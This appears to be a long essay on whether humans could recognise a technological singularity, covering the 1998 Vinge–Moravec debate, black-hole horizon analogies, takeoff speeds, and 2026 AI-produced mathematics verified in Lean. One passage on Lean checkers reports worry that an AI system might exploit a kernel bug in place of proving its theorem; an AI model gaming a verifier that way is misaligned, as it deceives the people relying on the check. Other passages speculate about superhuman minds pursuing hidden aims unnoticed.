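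On this view, how well one mind can grasp the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. Understanding superhuman minds might require new concepts, but Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to humans. He pointed out how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. Individuals can handle only limited complexity, but groups already understand things that none of their members do. He saw the usual "fog of possibilities" rather than a wall across the future.

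Hanson is more convincing about the nature of other minds than about their work. Somebody who learns that a machine proved a theorem by checking ten billion cases understands in a general way what the machine did, but can't check the cases. With enough paper and time, a person could in principle carry out every step of any computer program, but they might finish without any idea of what the steps were for. Similarly, if a company achieves something that no employee understands, there may be no one there who could say, as Moravec hoped to, that it was quite clear what was going on.

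Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way, though perhaps slowly. His intuition was still against it, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, similar to Hanson's, increasingly plausible. He described a superhuman whose conscious self was not much deeper than a human's. An enormous organisation of simpler, unconscious processes would sort and compare information and pass the results up to that conscious self, so the creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge found this fairly easy to imagine because people already depend heavily on unconscious mental processes.

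This brings Vinge closer to Hanson, but it is awkward for Moravec. A creature like this could hold an ordinary conversation but might be unable to explain its best ideas, because it never consciously worked them out. If Moravec became one, he might be right about nearly everything, often without knowing why. He would have kept up by any outside measure. The second step of the argument assumes he would also understand what was happening, but that is much less certain.

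### Knowing that something is beyond you

Even if Vinge's intuition is correct and ordinary people could never understand a superhuman world, they might still recognise that they were living in one. The third step of the argument is mistaken because people can know that something exceeds their understanding without understanding it.

Yudkowsky's example is a game against a much stronger chess program. A weak player can't foresee the program's moves, since anyone who could foresee them could play just as well by making them. But the same player can be almost certain that the program will win. This prediction depends on knowing the program's goal and how good it is at achieving it, and doesn't require knowing how it will win.

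A bystander who knows that machines have taken over invention is in the same position and needs only the concept "better at this than we are".

People also seldom fall behind all at once. A chemist who can no longer make sense of new papers after following her field for twenty years still knows what she learned before, so she is well placed to notice that something has changed, and roughly when. She could also ask someone who has kept up. She might be unable to check the answer, but she would understand "a machine wrote these, and no unaided chemist can follow them".

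Chess makes recognition unusually easy because the rules determine what counts as winning and both players can see the result on the board. A superhuman mind might have aims that nobody else knew about, in activities that nobody was scoring. Vinge was describing such a case when he suggested that people might mistake such a mind for a force of nature. In a message from the debate that Finney and colleagues preserve, he divided the possibilities, for planning purposes, into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and a null case, which covered both a singularity that doesn't happen and one that people can't recognise.

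Hal Finney, another participant, tried to make the comparison with animals more exact. Insects probably understand nothing at all, so pointing out that they don't understand people is unhelpful. He asked whether they could predict people in the ways that matter to an insect. A butterfly behaves as though a large approaching animal might be a threat, which works reasonably well because some of the people who approach butterflies are trying to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived among people. Finney concluded that people might predict simple aspects of posthuman behaviour while missing nearly everything else about it.

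His insects support that conclusion, but they also suggest that people might not recognise a superior intelligence. A butterfly avoids a person much as it would avoid a cow, without detecting intelligence. People could similarly learn that certain investments always lost money, or that certain projects always ran into trouble, and plan sensibly around these facts for years without suspecting that a superior mind was responsible.

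The third step is therefore too strong, but it isn't baseless. People who fall behind can recognise a superior mind by comparing its achievements with human ones, but they may well miss it if those achievements are hidden or take a form that nobody thinks to compare.

### A singularity for somebody

Moravec and Vinge could both be right if what counts as a singularity depends on the observer. The same events could then be incomprehensible to a bystander and routine to a participant, and there would be no fact, independent of the observer, about whether a singularity had happened.

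In the message that contains his null case, Vinge gave the example of people who copy their minds into computers and then run the copies much faster. He wrote that the copies would not become much greater within themselves, but that a form of superhumanity would exist for the outside world. Outsiders would receive centuries of thought in weeks, while the copies would have spent those centuries working at what was, for them, a normal pace.

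Chislenko's "Concept Horizon" makes the term depend on the observer. Every prediction, he noted, has an observer who chooses some quantities and estimates them for a certain time ahead. He thought forecasts of population or the weather might be fairly accurate but no longer described what mattered about civilisation, and that nobody had an adequate model of what did. For most people, he concluded, civilisation was already unpredictable. The future would remain about equally confusing to them, whether it changed faster or slower. But he expected research organisations to build increasingly accurate models of the whole system, so an institution might predict further ahead than anyone who worked for it.

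If Chislenko was right about most people, they passed their horizon without noticing. The world never suddenly became confusing to them, because most had never tried to understand it in the terms he had in mind.

Lorrey claimed that nobody would ever reach the singularity, and illustrated this with a chart of advancement against time on which observers always place themselves at the level marked "human". They see anything far below them as savage or animal life and anything far above them as superhuman. As observers advance, the labels move up with them. He thought they might also come to regard simpler creatures as human if the two could communicate. He expected society to divide into groups that could not understand one another, like an extreme generation gap in which the version of a person's software mattered more than their age.

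Part of his claim is only about labels. People may well go on calling themselves human whatever they become, just as they always call the current day "today", but we can infer little from that about what will happen to them.

Lorrey's claim about foresight is more substantial. Suppose that people can see 100 steps of progress ahead and that five steps happen each year, so their horizon is 20 years away. Enhancement then lets them see 150 steps ahead, but progress speeds up to ten steps a year, so the horizon is now only 15 years away. In general, the horizon recedes only if foresight grows by a larger factor than the pace of change. Lorrey assumed that the two effects would offset each other but gave no reason why they should. Even if they didn't, he could say that the horizon was still ahead. But people who used to see 20 years ahead and could now see only a month would have good grounds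 for thinking that they had reached something.

When Lorrey suggested that his internet-using circle was already beyond the singularity for some people, the writer Damien Broderick joked that this must be why those people used such awestruck terms as "geek" and "nerd". People who couldn't follow what early internet enthusiasts were doing generally did not regard them as superior beings. Den Otter objected more seriously that all of these people belonged to one species and differed mainly in knowledge, whereas a superintelligence would be like a completely alien form of life.

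A relational singularity can therefore be so ordinary that it hardly deserves the name, and the wheel example had the same problem. But the relational reading undermines the conclusion of the numbered argument. The second step shows only that participants have no singularity of their own, and they could still recognise that one was happening to other people. If Moravec kept up with the accelerating change and found that his old colleagues could no longer follow his explanations, he would have excellent evidence of a singularity for them and all the concepts he needed to describe it.

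### The embryo and the child

Vinge discussed the comparison with a horizon three days after Lorrey's post, in a message that Finney and colleagues also preserve. He agreed that a person who became greater than human "would regard the singularity more properly as a horizon", which is almost what Moravec had told him sixteen years earlier. But Vinge still preferred "singularity", and gave two main reasons.

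One reason was the size of the change, which he thought would very likely be comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. "Horizon" reminded him of earlier technological changes, to which the human mind had been flexible enough to adapt. But he added that augmented participants might cope easily even with this change. With that qualification, the reason applies to bystanders and does not answer Moravec's objection.

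His other reason is a better reply to Moravec. The horizon metaphor suggests that one traveller walks towards the horizon and sees further on the way, but Vinge doubted that the same person would be there at the end. He compared the change to the development of a four-cell embryo into a child. That change is so large that it seems odd to say the embryo has travelled towards its horizon, even though the child includes whatever the embryo was and could be called an enhanced embryo. Vinge did see one advantage in the metaphor, that it implies continuing change.

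Vinge was also thinking of distributed computing, in which a system runs as many processes on many machines. If some of those processes had human abilities or greater, he expected strange things to happen to the idea of a persistent self. He had described such a world in a 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies to the commentators. That world contains billions of connected minds, many of them superhuman, and the boundaries between them constantly shift. Large minds form to work on very complex problems and later break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size, for other tasks. The losers in a competition carry on as part of what follows, much as bacteria pass useful genes to one another.

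If Moravec joined a system like that, it is hard to say who would be following the transition by the end. Several minds might each understand all of it and have all his memories, but none of them would have to be him.

The embryo comparison overstates the problem. An enhanced adult would begin with memories, plans and some understanding of their own growth, none of which an embryo has. A child growing up is a closer comparison. The change is large, but adults remember some of it and usually understand it better than they did at the time. The distributed case is harder to answer, because the merging and splitting would affect the memories too.

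Chislenko replied differently to the worry about identity. He agreed that changing familiar things beyond recognition looks much like destroying them, even when the change is an improvement, and he called this "death forward". But he considered the problem subjective and thought it had a simple solution, which was to think of oneself as a process rather than a fixed thing. This doesn't prove that anybody survives, but it does mean that two people could go through the same enhancement, one looking forward to it as growth and the other fearing it as death.

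Recognising a transition may depend less on any one mind surviving all of it than on memory. A succession of minds could follow the whole transition between them, each understanding the step that took place in its own time. But to know how far they had come, the later minds would need reliable records of what the earlier ones were like and what they had found difficult. If each mind discarded or rewrote its predecessor's memories, each might understand its own step, but none would realise how large the whole change had been.

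## What the comparison with black holes implies about noticing

Moravec expected to understand the transition from the inside, while Vinge expected outsiders to lose sight of it. Similarly, a person falling into a large black hole would cross the edge without noticing anything, and nobody watching from far away would ever see the crossing. Vinge and Kurzweil both used black holes to explain the word "singularity", but they did not always mean the same part of a black hole.

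### The edge and the centre

A black hole is a region that nothing can leave, not even light, and the event horizon is its boundary. A gravitational singularity is a breakdown in spacetime. In the standard picture, one lies at the black hole's centre, where gravity crushes matter without limit. The horizon can be a long way from the singularity. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, the distance is about three kilometres. It grows in proportion to the mass, so for a billion suns it is about three billion kilometres.

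Vinge's 1983 article compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole to convey that it was impenetrable, but an outsider's view already stops at the horizon. The writer Kevin Kelly confused the two in 2006, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, when he described a threshold past which no information escapes and called it a singularity. The confusion is understandable, because prediction fails in both places. Stephen Hawking wrote, in a sentence that the Long Now Foundation reprinted in an essay on Vinge's idea, that the laws of science and our ability to predict would break down at the singularity. At the horizon the laws still hold, but outsiders get no information from beyond it. Writers on technology mostly claim that people can't see what comes next, and rarely that the laws of nature will fail, so the horizon is the closer comparison.

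Kurzweil (2006) accepted this in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, his reply to Kelly, where he said the metaphor was "not to a point of infinity, but rather to the event horizon". He has not used the metaphor consistently. In 2002, in a published exchange with the philosopher Max More, he had described the event horizon as a place of infinite density. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, again explains the word "singularity" by the infinitely dense centre of a black hole, while denying that rates of change will become infinite.

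Even the 2006 version contains a mistake, since Kurzweil wrote that densities at the horizon are large, when they need not be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a couple of hundred million solar masses of water at ordinary density would lie inside its own horizon. Conditions at the horizon of a large enough black hole can therefore be quite mild.

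### The fall from both sides

Suppose a woman falls into a black hole of a billion solar masses and flashes a light at every tick of her watch. Distant observers receive the flashes at longer and longer intervals, because her light takes longer to escape the closer she is to the horizon. They never receive the flash she sends as she crosses. To them she seems to freeze just outside, although her light soon becomes too red and faint to detect. Ruffini and Wheeler (1971), in *Introducing the black hole*, calculated how quickly a collapsing star of one solar mass appears to settle into this frozen state. The remaining difference between the star's appearance and that state shrinks by a constant factor about every 10 microseconds. This time is proportional to the mass, so for the woman's black hole it would be nearly three hours.

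Her watch seems to run normally, and she notices nothing special as she crosses the horizon. Near a small black hole, she would die before reaching it, because gravity would pull so much harder on her feet than on her head that it would tear her apart. But this difference at the horizon decreases with the square of the black hole's mass, and she would not feel it if the black hole had the mass of a billion suns. She would then have at most a little over four hours before reaching the singularity, and the stretching would kill her on the way. No engine could save her, because once she is inside the horizon, the singularity lies in her future whichever way she moves.

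Ruffini and Wheeler gave an example in which nothing violent happens. A cloud of dust, about 18 light years in radius and trillions of times thinner than air, contracts under its own gravity to a hundred-thousandth of its original size. By then the cloud is inside its own horizon, but it is still dust, about a tenth as dense as water. Someone in the cloud could study the grains around them and find nothing unusual.

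Someone who crosses a black hole's horizon doesn't notice, and outsiders can't see the crossing, but outsiders can infer that the black hole is there from its effects. *The Many Definitions of a Black Hole* (Curiel, 2018) dates near-unanimous acceptance of black holes among physicists to the early 2000s, after a decade of infrared observations had shown that a supermassive one lies at the centre of the Milky Way. Astronomers had not watched anything cross its horizon. Bystanders to a technological singularity might similarly infer a superhuman mind from its achievements.

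### Why no instrument finds the horizon

Better instruments would not help the falling woman locate the horizon. The horizon is the boundary between places from which light can eventually get arbitrarily far away and places from which it can't, and whether a ray gets away depends on everything that happens to it later. The horizon's position today therefore depends on what somebody throws into the black hole tomorrow. As Curiel explains, one would need the whole history of spacetime, including its future, to say where the horizon is.

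Booth worked through an example in *Black hole boundaries* (2005). A shell of matter collapses and forms a black hole, whose horizon settles at a constant size. Later a second shell falls in, and the horizon starts growing before the shell reaches it. This follows from how the horizon is defined, though it looks like foresight. A ray of light that starts just outside the old horizon seems to be escaping until the second shell closes in and the added gravity traps it. Since the ray could never have escaped, it started inside the horizon by definition. Until the second shell arrived, an observer beside the ray would have measured exactly the same things if no shell had been coming.

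A horizon can form even in flat, empty spacetime, for example inside a hollow shell that has yet to collapse. *Black-to-White Hole Scenario* (2020) concludes that a horizon might be forming across the page now, and the reader would not find out for a very long time.

Chalmers's definition of a singularity has a milder form of the same problem, because whether an intelligence explosion has begun depends on how later generations of machines turn out. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon, a term borrowed from black holes, where nobody on the spot can verify that they have crossed it.

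Physicists who need an answer sooner use a substitute, the apparent horizon. This is a surface from which outgoing light rays start out parallel instead of spreading apart, and it depends on conditions now. *Black holes and black hole thermodynamics without event horizons* (2008) describes how simulations of merging black holes use such surfaces because they are far easier to locate. Curiel lists the drawbacks that no single observer could check the whole surface at once, that its presence depends on how one divides spacetime into space and time, and that something inside it might later get out. People who adopt a practical test for a technological singularity would similarly get an earlier answer, with a real chance that it is wrong.

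### A breakdown that better coordinates remove

For a black hole that doesn't rotate, the part of the geometry that matters to someone falling straight in is

ds² = −(1 − 2m/r)dt² + dr²/(1 − 2m/r)

Here ds² is the interval between two nearby events, t is the time measured by a distant clock, r labels distance from the centre, and m is the mass expressed as a length. At r = 2m, the Schwarzschild radius, the first coefficient becomes zero and the second becomes infinite. If these values are taken at face value, spacetime breaks down there, at the horizon.

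Kruskal coordinates, which replace r and t with two other labels, describe the same geometry without breaking down at r = 2m. The curvature there is finite, and only the breakdown at r = 0 remains. The distant clock's time goes to infinity before the faller crosses r = 2m, but this means only that its readings don't cover her whole journey. Ruffini and Wheeler compare this to Zeno's paradox, in which one can list endless moments before Achilles catches the tortoise, although he does overtake it.

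Geroch (1968), in *What is a Singularity in General Relativity?*, wrote that such a "coordinate singularity" comes from the physicist's choice of coordinates and is not a property of spacetime. He noted that the solar system has one too, along a line from the centre of the sun towards the constellation Draco, because astronomers sometimes use that line as the axis when they calculate orbits. He also gave a formula for spacetime in which the time term is −dt²/t², which becomes infinite at t = 0. Relabelling time as T = log t turns this term into −dT², and the formula becomes that of ordinary flat spacetime. The apparent singularity at t = 0 is infinitely far in the past, so no clock ever passed through it.

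Moravec's claim that the break exists only for outsiders is close to saying that the technological singularity is a coordinate singularity. Bystanders describe events in concepts that stop working at some point, while participants with better concepts can follow events past it. The parallel supports his view that participants would experience no break. But Kruskal's coordinates remove only the infinity at the horizon, not the horizon itself, and the falling woman still can't come back or send a message out. Participants in a technological transition might likewise understand every step and still pass the last point at which anyone could have reversed it, so the absence of a noticeable break is poor evidence that nothing irreversible has happened.

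### What counts as a genuine singularity

If some singularities are only products of description, physicists need a way to identify the real ones. Geroch presented the difficulty as a dialogue between Sagredo and Salviati, two characters borrowed from Galileo. Sagredo suggests that spacetime is singular if its geometry is undefined at some point. Salviati replies that one could cut out the bad points and call what remains nonsingular. Sagredo then tries to rule out cutting, but Salviati sees no obvious way to tell that a piece is missing, since general relativity has no fixed background to compare with. Infinite values in the formulas don't establish a real singularity either, because a bad choice of coordinates can produce them. Even with infinite curvature, it is unclear where the curvature becomes infinite if that place isn't part of spacetime.

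Sagredo ends up defining a spacetime as free of singularities if every freely falling path in it continues indefinitely, and he accepts that this will count some harmless spacetimes as singular. Geroch then showed that the definition can also miss a singularity. He constructed a spacetime in which every freely falling path goes on forever, but a passenger in a rocket with limited fuel can follow a path that ends after a finite time.

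Incomplete paths, meaning paths that cannot be continued, are still the most widely accepted criterion for a singularity in spacetime, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has turned them into an entirely satisfactory definition. Curiel (2009), in *The Analysis of Singular Spacetimes*, argued that physicists don't need a single definition. Incomplete paths serve most purposes, other definitions suit other investigations, and the popular picture of points missing from spacetime has problems he thought insurmountable. The term "black hole" is no more settled. When he later asked physicists without warning what a black hole was, he got a startling variety of answers, and he traced many of their disagreements to definitions they had never stated. The 1998 debate about Vinge was very similar. But physicists can at least apply two definitions to the same equations and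 see exactly where they differ, which nobody can yet do with two definitions of a technological singularity.

The philosopher J. B. Manchak proposed a version of the criterion in which a freely falling observer never records some reading on her watch, though nothing near her rules it out. She can't notice the missing reading, because she isn't there to take it. She may get plenty of warning, as in a black hole, where the stretching grows as she approaches the centre. Vinge's doubt about whether the same person would still exist at the end of an enhancement resembles this more than a horizon. If Vinge was right, Moravec's own path might stop while everything around it continued, and Moravec would not be there to report it.

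### Where the comparison fails

The falling woman can calculate when she will cross the horizon, by her own watch, if she first measures the black hole's mass from the orbits of objects around it and uses that to find the Schwarzschild radius. This is consistent with the rule about local measurements, because she relies on a survey of the whole object and assumes that nothing heavy will fall in later. *What Do Black Holes Teach Us About Wigner's Friend?* (2026) confirms that a local description of the horizon is possible in a special class of symmetric spacetimes. A technological singularity would be harder to notice than a horizon in this respect, because society has no quantity corresponding to the mass and no formula for turning one into a date.

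In most other respects, a technological singularity should be easier to notice than the crossing of a black hole's horizon. No message can get out of a black hole, but an enhanced Moravec could still talk to his old colleagues, who would know if they didn't understand him.

A prediction horizon is a limit on knowledge, so learning can move it. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More, like Lorrey, expected the horizon to move further out as people advanced. Kurzweil agreed that enhancement might make changes comprehensible when they came, at least "to someone", though possibly only to a superintelligence. By contrast, no amount of study lets an outsider see past an event horizon. In 2006 Kurzweil tried to soften this contrast by noting that Hawking radiation, the faint glow that theory predicts from black holes, might carry information about the interior. He added that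 people can use their intelligence to infer what the interior is like, and can do the same for life after the singularity. But physicists make that inference from equations that they have tested elsewhere and that continue smoothly through the horizon. Forecasters have no comparable theory of society, so the physicists' success gives little reason to expect that forecasters can do the same.

A black hole's event horizon doesn't depend on who is looking, unlike the "traveling mirage" that Kelly says moves along with us. The blog post *The event horizon is near* points out that to someone falling in, the horizon always appears to be further down, yet she still crosses it. If a technological singularity is a point of no return, its always seeming to lie ahead isn't evidence that nobody reaches it. If it is only a limit on how far ahead people can predict, Kelly's mirage is a fair description,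 but people can measure how far away it is by checking how many years ahead their old forecasts stayed useful and whether that number is shrinking.

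## Too slow or too fast to follow in one lifetime

Someone falling into a large black hole misses the horizon because nothing nearby marks it. People can also fail to recognise a great change because of its speed. If hardly any of it happens within one life, they may never notice it, even though they have plenty of time to understand the world around them. A change so fast that nobody can learn how one stage works before the next replaces it is hard to overlook, but people may be unable to follow it.

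### Growth in seventy years

Hanson puts the doubling time of output at 909 years for the farming economy and 6.3 years for the industrial one. If output doubles every D years, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a life of L years. For a farmer who lives to 70, the factor is 2^(70/909), or about 1.055. The economy therefore grows by about 5.5 per cent over the farmer's lifetime, and one bad harvest could hide all of that growth. Output takes about 13 such lifetimes to double.

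Even 5.5 per cent may overstate the change a farmer could see. In a growth model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg describes, output per person stays at subsistence level, so growth only adds people. After 70 years, a village of 200 would have 11 more inhabitants, and everyone there would be as poor as their great-grandparents were.

If output doubles every 6.3 years, it grows about 2,200-fold in a lifetime. That is more than 11 per cent a year, much faster than the world economy grows. With a more cautious doubling time of 15 years, or nearly 5 per cent a year, output still grows 25-fold. Nobody could miss that growth, but people would have 15 years to get used to each doubling.

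Another change as large as farming or industry would cut Hanson's doubling time for the economy to about two weeks, or to between three weeks and three months if the industrial doubling time is 15 years. Two past transitions are weak evidence for a third, and the estimates already vary widely.

At two weeks per doubling, the economy would grow as much in 26 hours as it did in the farmer's whole life, and 25-fold in about 65 days. During a student's four-year degree, output would double more than 100 times, growing by a factor of more than 10³¹. That is physically absurd, so growth would have to slow down long before the student graduated. The whole transformation could still happen without the student noticing, during the introductory courses.

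### Hard, soft and null cases

In 1998, Vinge distinguished three cases. A hard takeoff takes hours to months, and a soft takeoff takes years or as long as a century. In the null case, the singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)".

The most extreme version he described to Orban takes about a hundred hours. If it began at six on a Friday evening, it would end by ten on Tuesday night, and a bystander would sleep through about a third of it. The developers might notice early on that their system was improving unusually fast, but they would have very little time to find out whether the improvement would last. Economic statistics would come out weeks too late. Bystanders would see the results but not the steps that led to them if the new intelligence acted on the physical world, and might only hear about it afterwards if it stayed inside computer networks.

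Most of Vinge's friends found this speed unbelievable. He found it frightening but not so implausible, and gave two analogies. One was his usual comparison with animals, to which Stone Age hunters must have seemed to change their methods impossibly fast. He also recalled that the Slammer computer worm had reached nearly every machine it could infect worldwide in about 20 minutes. The worm is the weaker analogy because it was only spreading copies of a finished program, which is little evidence of how fast anything can invent.

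A takeoff lasting several months would give people time to notice it, argue about it and perhaps run tests, though much of what they learned would soon be out of date.

If a soft takeoff lasted a century, nobody who lived 70 years would see both its start and its end. Someone born in year 40 would grow up with machines that had astonished their grandparents, and might find each later improvement easy to understand. They would need records or their grandparents' accounts to know how much the machines had improved.

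The early pace of a takeoff can also be a poor guide to its later pace. Vinge thought that the amplification of human intelligence might develop slowly and then become explosive, and that it could "sneak up on us" from research that didn't seem relevant to the public. Someone who had watched 30 years of gradual progress would reasonably call it a soft takeoff, but it could become explosive within a week.

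Vinge thought the second most likely outcome, after a very hard takeoff, was that no singularity would happen because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. An observer in that world would see unreliable programs and decades of failed forecasts, and would report that no singularity had happened. An observer who lived through a singularity they couldn't recognise might report the same thing, so the report alone isn't enough to tell which world they are in.

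### Longer lives and faster minds

What a person can notice and follow depends on how long they live and how quickly they learn. A farmer who lived for a thousand years would see output more than double. People with ordinary lifespans can also detect such slow changes if they have good records. A clerk with centuries of tax rolls, for example, can find a trend that no taxpayer noticed.

Faster thinking would help when change is too fast to follow. A mind running 400 times faster than a human one would experience about 15 years between two-week doublings, as much time as people have between doublings at the cautious industrial rate. In Vinge's hundred hours, it would have more than four and a half years to follow events. If it ran a million times faster, the figure Vinge gives, it would have over 11,000 years.

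This is one way Moravec could experience a change as gradual when it looked instantaneous to everybody else, but he would have to be running at that speed already when it began. Vinge expected enhancement to help people understand the transition mainly if it took years. Very few people could be enhanced in time if it took only a few days.

A very fast mind would also face the farmer's problem. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, an outside economy that doubled every 15 years would seem to take 15 million years to double. The mind could follow its own society in detail, but the human world would seem to stand still.

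A limited period of calendar time can contain an unlimited amount of thought. Suppose a mind doubles its speed after each year of its own experience. Its first year takes one calendar year, its second takes six months and its third takes three months. However many years of thought it completes, the total calendar time stays under two years.

Real hardware would have a maximum speed. If the doubling stopped after 20 steps, at about a million times the original speed, the mind would have lived through 21 years in just under two calendar years. The last ten of those years would take about eight and a half hours. A bystander could sleep through that decade, while the mind would experience a steady one doubling per year.

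Tipler's collapsing universe has no such maximum. Its final moment arrives after a finite time on a clock carried by the inhabitants, but they never experience that moment, and Sandberg adds that there is no "after". The inhabitants could predict this singularity, but nobody could look back and date it.

Even with extra time, a fast mind may lack the concepts it needs to understand something. In the 1998 debate, More pointed out that a very fast human-level mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would need the cooperation of slower minds. To a mind running at a million times human speed, a one-day experiment would seem to take more than 2,700 years.

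### People who would barely notice

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thought that most of humanity would not take part in a singularity. He wrote in the same debate that if a small group moved beyond everyone else's view, it wouldn't affect the majority, who would "barely be aware anyway". He also argued that a "resistive term" could make any singularity non-singular. In physics, a little friction can turn an infinite response into a large but finite one. In society, the friction would be glitches and failures of power or support, because nothing works perfectly.

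Benford also expected the departing group to need protection from "outraged humanity". This is hard to reconcile with his other prediction, because people can't be outraged by something they have barely noticed. His remark that commanding physical power would mean dealing with everybody else may resolve the conflict. People who had ignored a superhuman discussion of geometry for years might notice it within a week if it needed their electricity.

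Nielsen suggested another reason life might carry on. Superintelligent machines might occupy a niche that humans don't use, much as people and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on earth. Human life would remain about as predictable as before in the areas the machines ignored.

Max More expected people to see a "Surge, not a Singularity". He thought that even if superintelligence arrived suddenly, its effects would be continuous, because it would need money, organisations and physical equipment. The pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed humans. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, since they first had to reorganise their work. If More was right, people would notice the economy changing faster, but they could not tell from this which day superintelligence had arrived.

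The size of the gap between groups depends on how quickly new technology spreads. Sandberg, who also took part in the debate, gave the example of mobile phones in Sweden, which almost nobody but the rich had in the 1980s but a sizeable share of the population had by 1998. If output doubles every 15 years, a ten-year delay puts the leaders only about 1.6 times ahead. If it doubles every two weeks, a ten-week delay puts them 32 times ahead. Friction slows the leaders too, but it widens the gap if it mainly slows the spread of their technology.

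### The 722 manuscripts

Most of the delays that More described do not apply to mathematics. A proof needs no factory or permit, so a fast system can produce proofs as quickly as it can work them out. The delay comes when people try to check them.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result.

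If one mathematician spent a month checking each of the 722 manuscripts, she would need slightly more than 60 years. The month is only an assumption. At a day each, she would finish in about two years, but one of the hardest might take her a year. She would also have to be an expert in everything from algebra to theoretical computer science. But 722 suitable mathematicians could share the work and finish in a month, so the profession might be able to check the whole release even though no one person could.

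Mathematicians noticed the change immediately. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026) describes researchers who stayed up all night to find out whether their work still had a future. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Heriot-Watt University, found that OpenAI had published solutions to probably eight of the ten most important problems he had dreamed of solving. He could see what had happened to his field long before anyone could read all the proofs. People with no interest in mathematics had much less reason to notice, as Benford would have expected.

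OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other papers and said its own audit had found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) instead says outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals.

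Three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish an error rate, because people had not checked the rest to the same standard. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the proofs that no computer had verified, which made up more than half of the total.

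Poor writing slowed the work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

### Confirming a proof without following it

About 42 per cent of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. Someone who trusts the kernel can accept the theorem without reading the steps.

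Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a larger example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. At ten seconds a line, someone reading eight hours a day for 250 days a year would need nearly 24 years to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

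The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because an author could otherwise add the difficult part as an axiom instead of proving it. He ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the same company, but others had done the same work separately.

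Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a successful check in Lean confirms the claim written at the top of a file, but not that this claim is the famous problem. Lean's library already contained a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two separate tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. A less famous problem may have no such statement, and then a person who understands the subject has to compare the code with the question.

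The checker might also contain a mistake. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean developer Joachim Breitner writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in the Lean kernel and other checkers. Some worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving its theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. He wrote a new checker, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The Riemann proof passed that checker too, so a bug is a much less likely explanation for the proof passing than it would have been a year earlier.

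The code also may not match the paper published with it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and released both a written proof and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So someone who studied the paper carefully might understand an argument that the computer never checked.

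Even a perfect check doesn't show why a theorem is true. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that reading a proof should give people a deep understanding of why. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, he asks whether he understands this proof and answers "Not yet". He recognised the result before he could follow it because he considers the computer's approval very good evidence. The computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does.

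GeekWeek compares such proofs to one feature of the singularity, the point at which people can no longer understand what AI does or discovers. The comparison fits the proof better than the result, because mathematicians have known exactly what the Riemann hypothesis says since the nineteenth century. They could recognise a solution as soon as they had a reliable way to check one. An unreadable proof of a theorem nobody had thought to ask about would be much easier to overlook.

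Alpöge was as close to the work as any human, and he could not follow all of it either. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. This counts against the idea that taking part is enough to let someone follow what is happening. It is weaker evidence against Moravec, because Moravec expected his own abilities to grow, while Alpöge had a very capable collaborator but an ordinary human brain.

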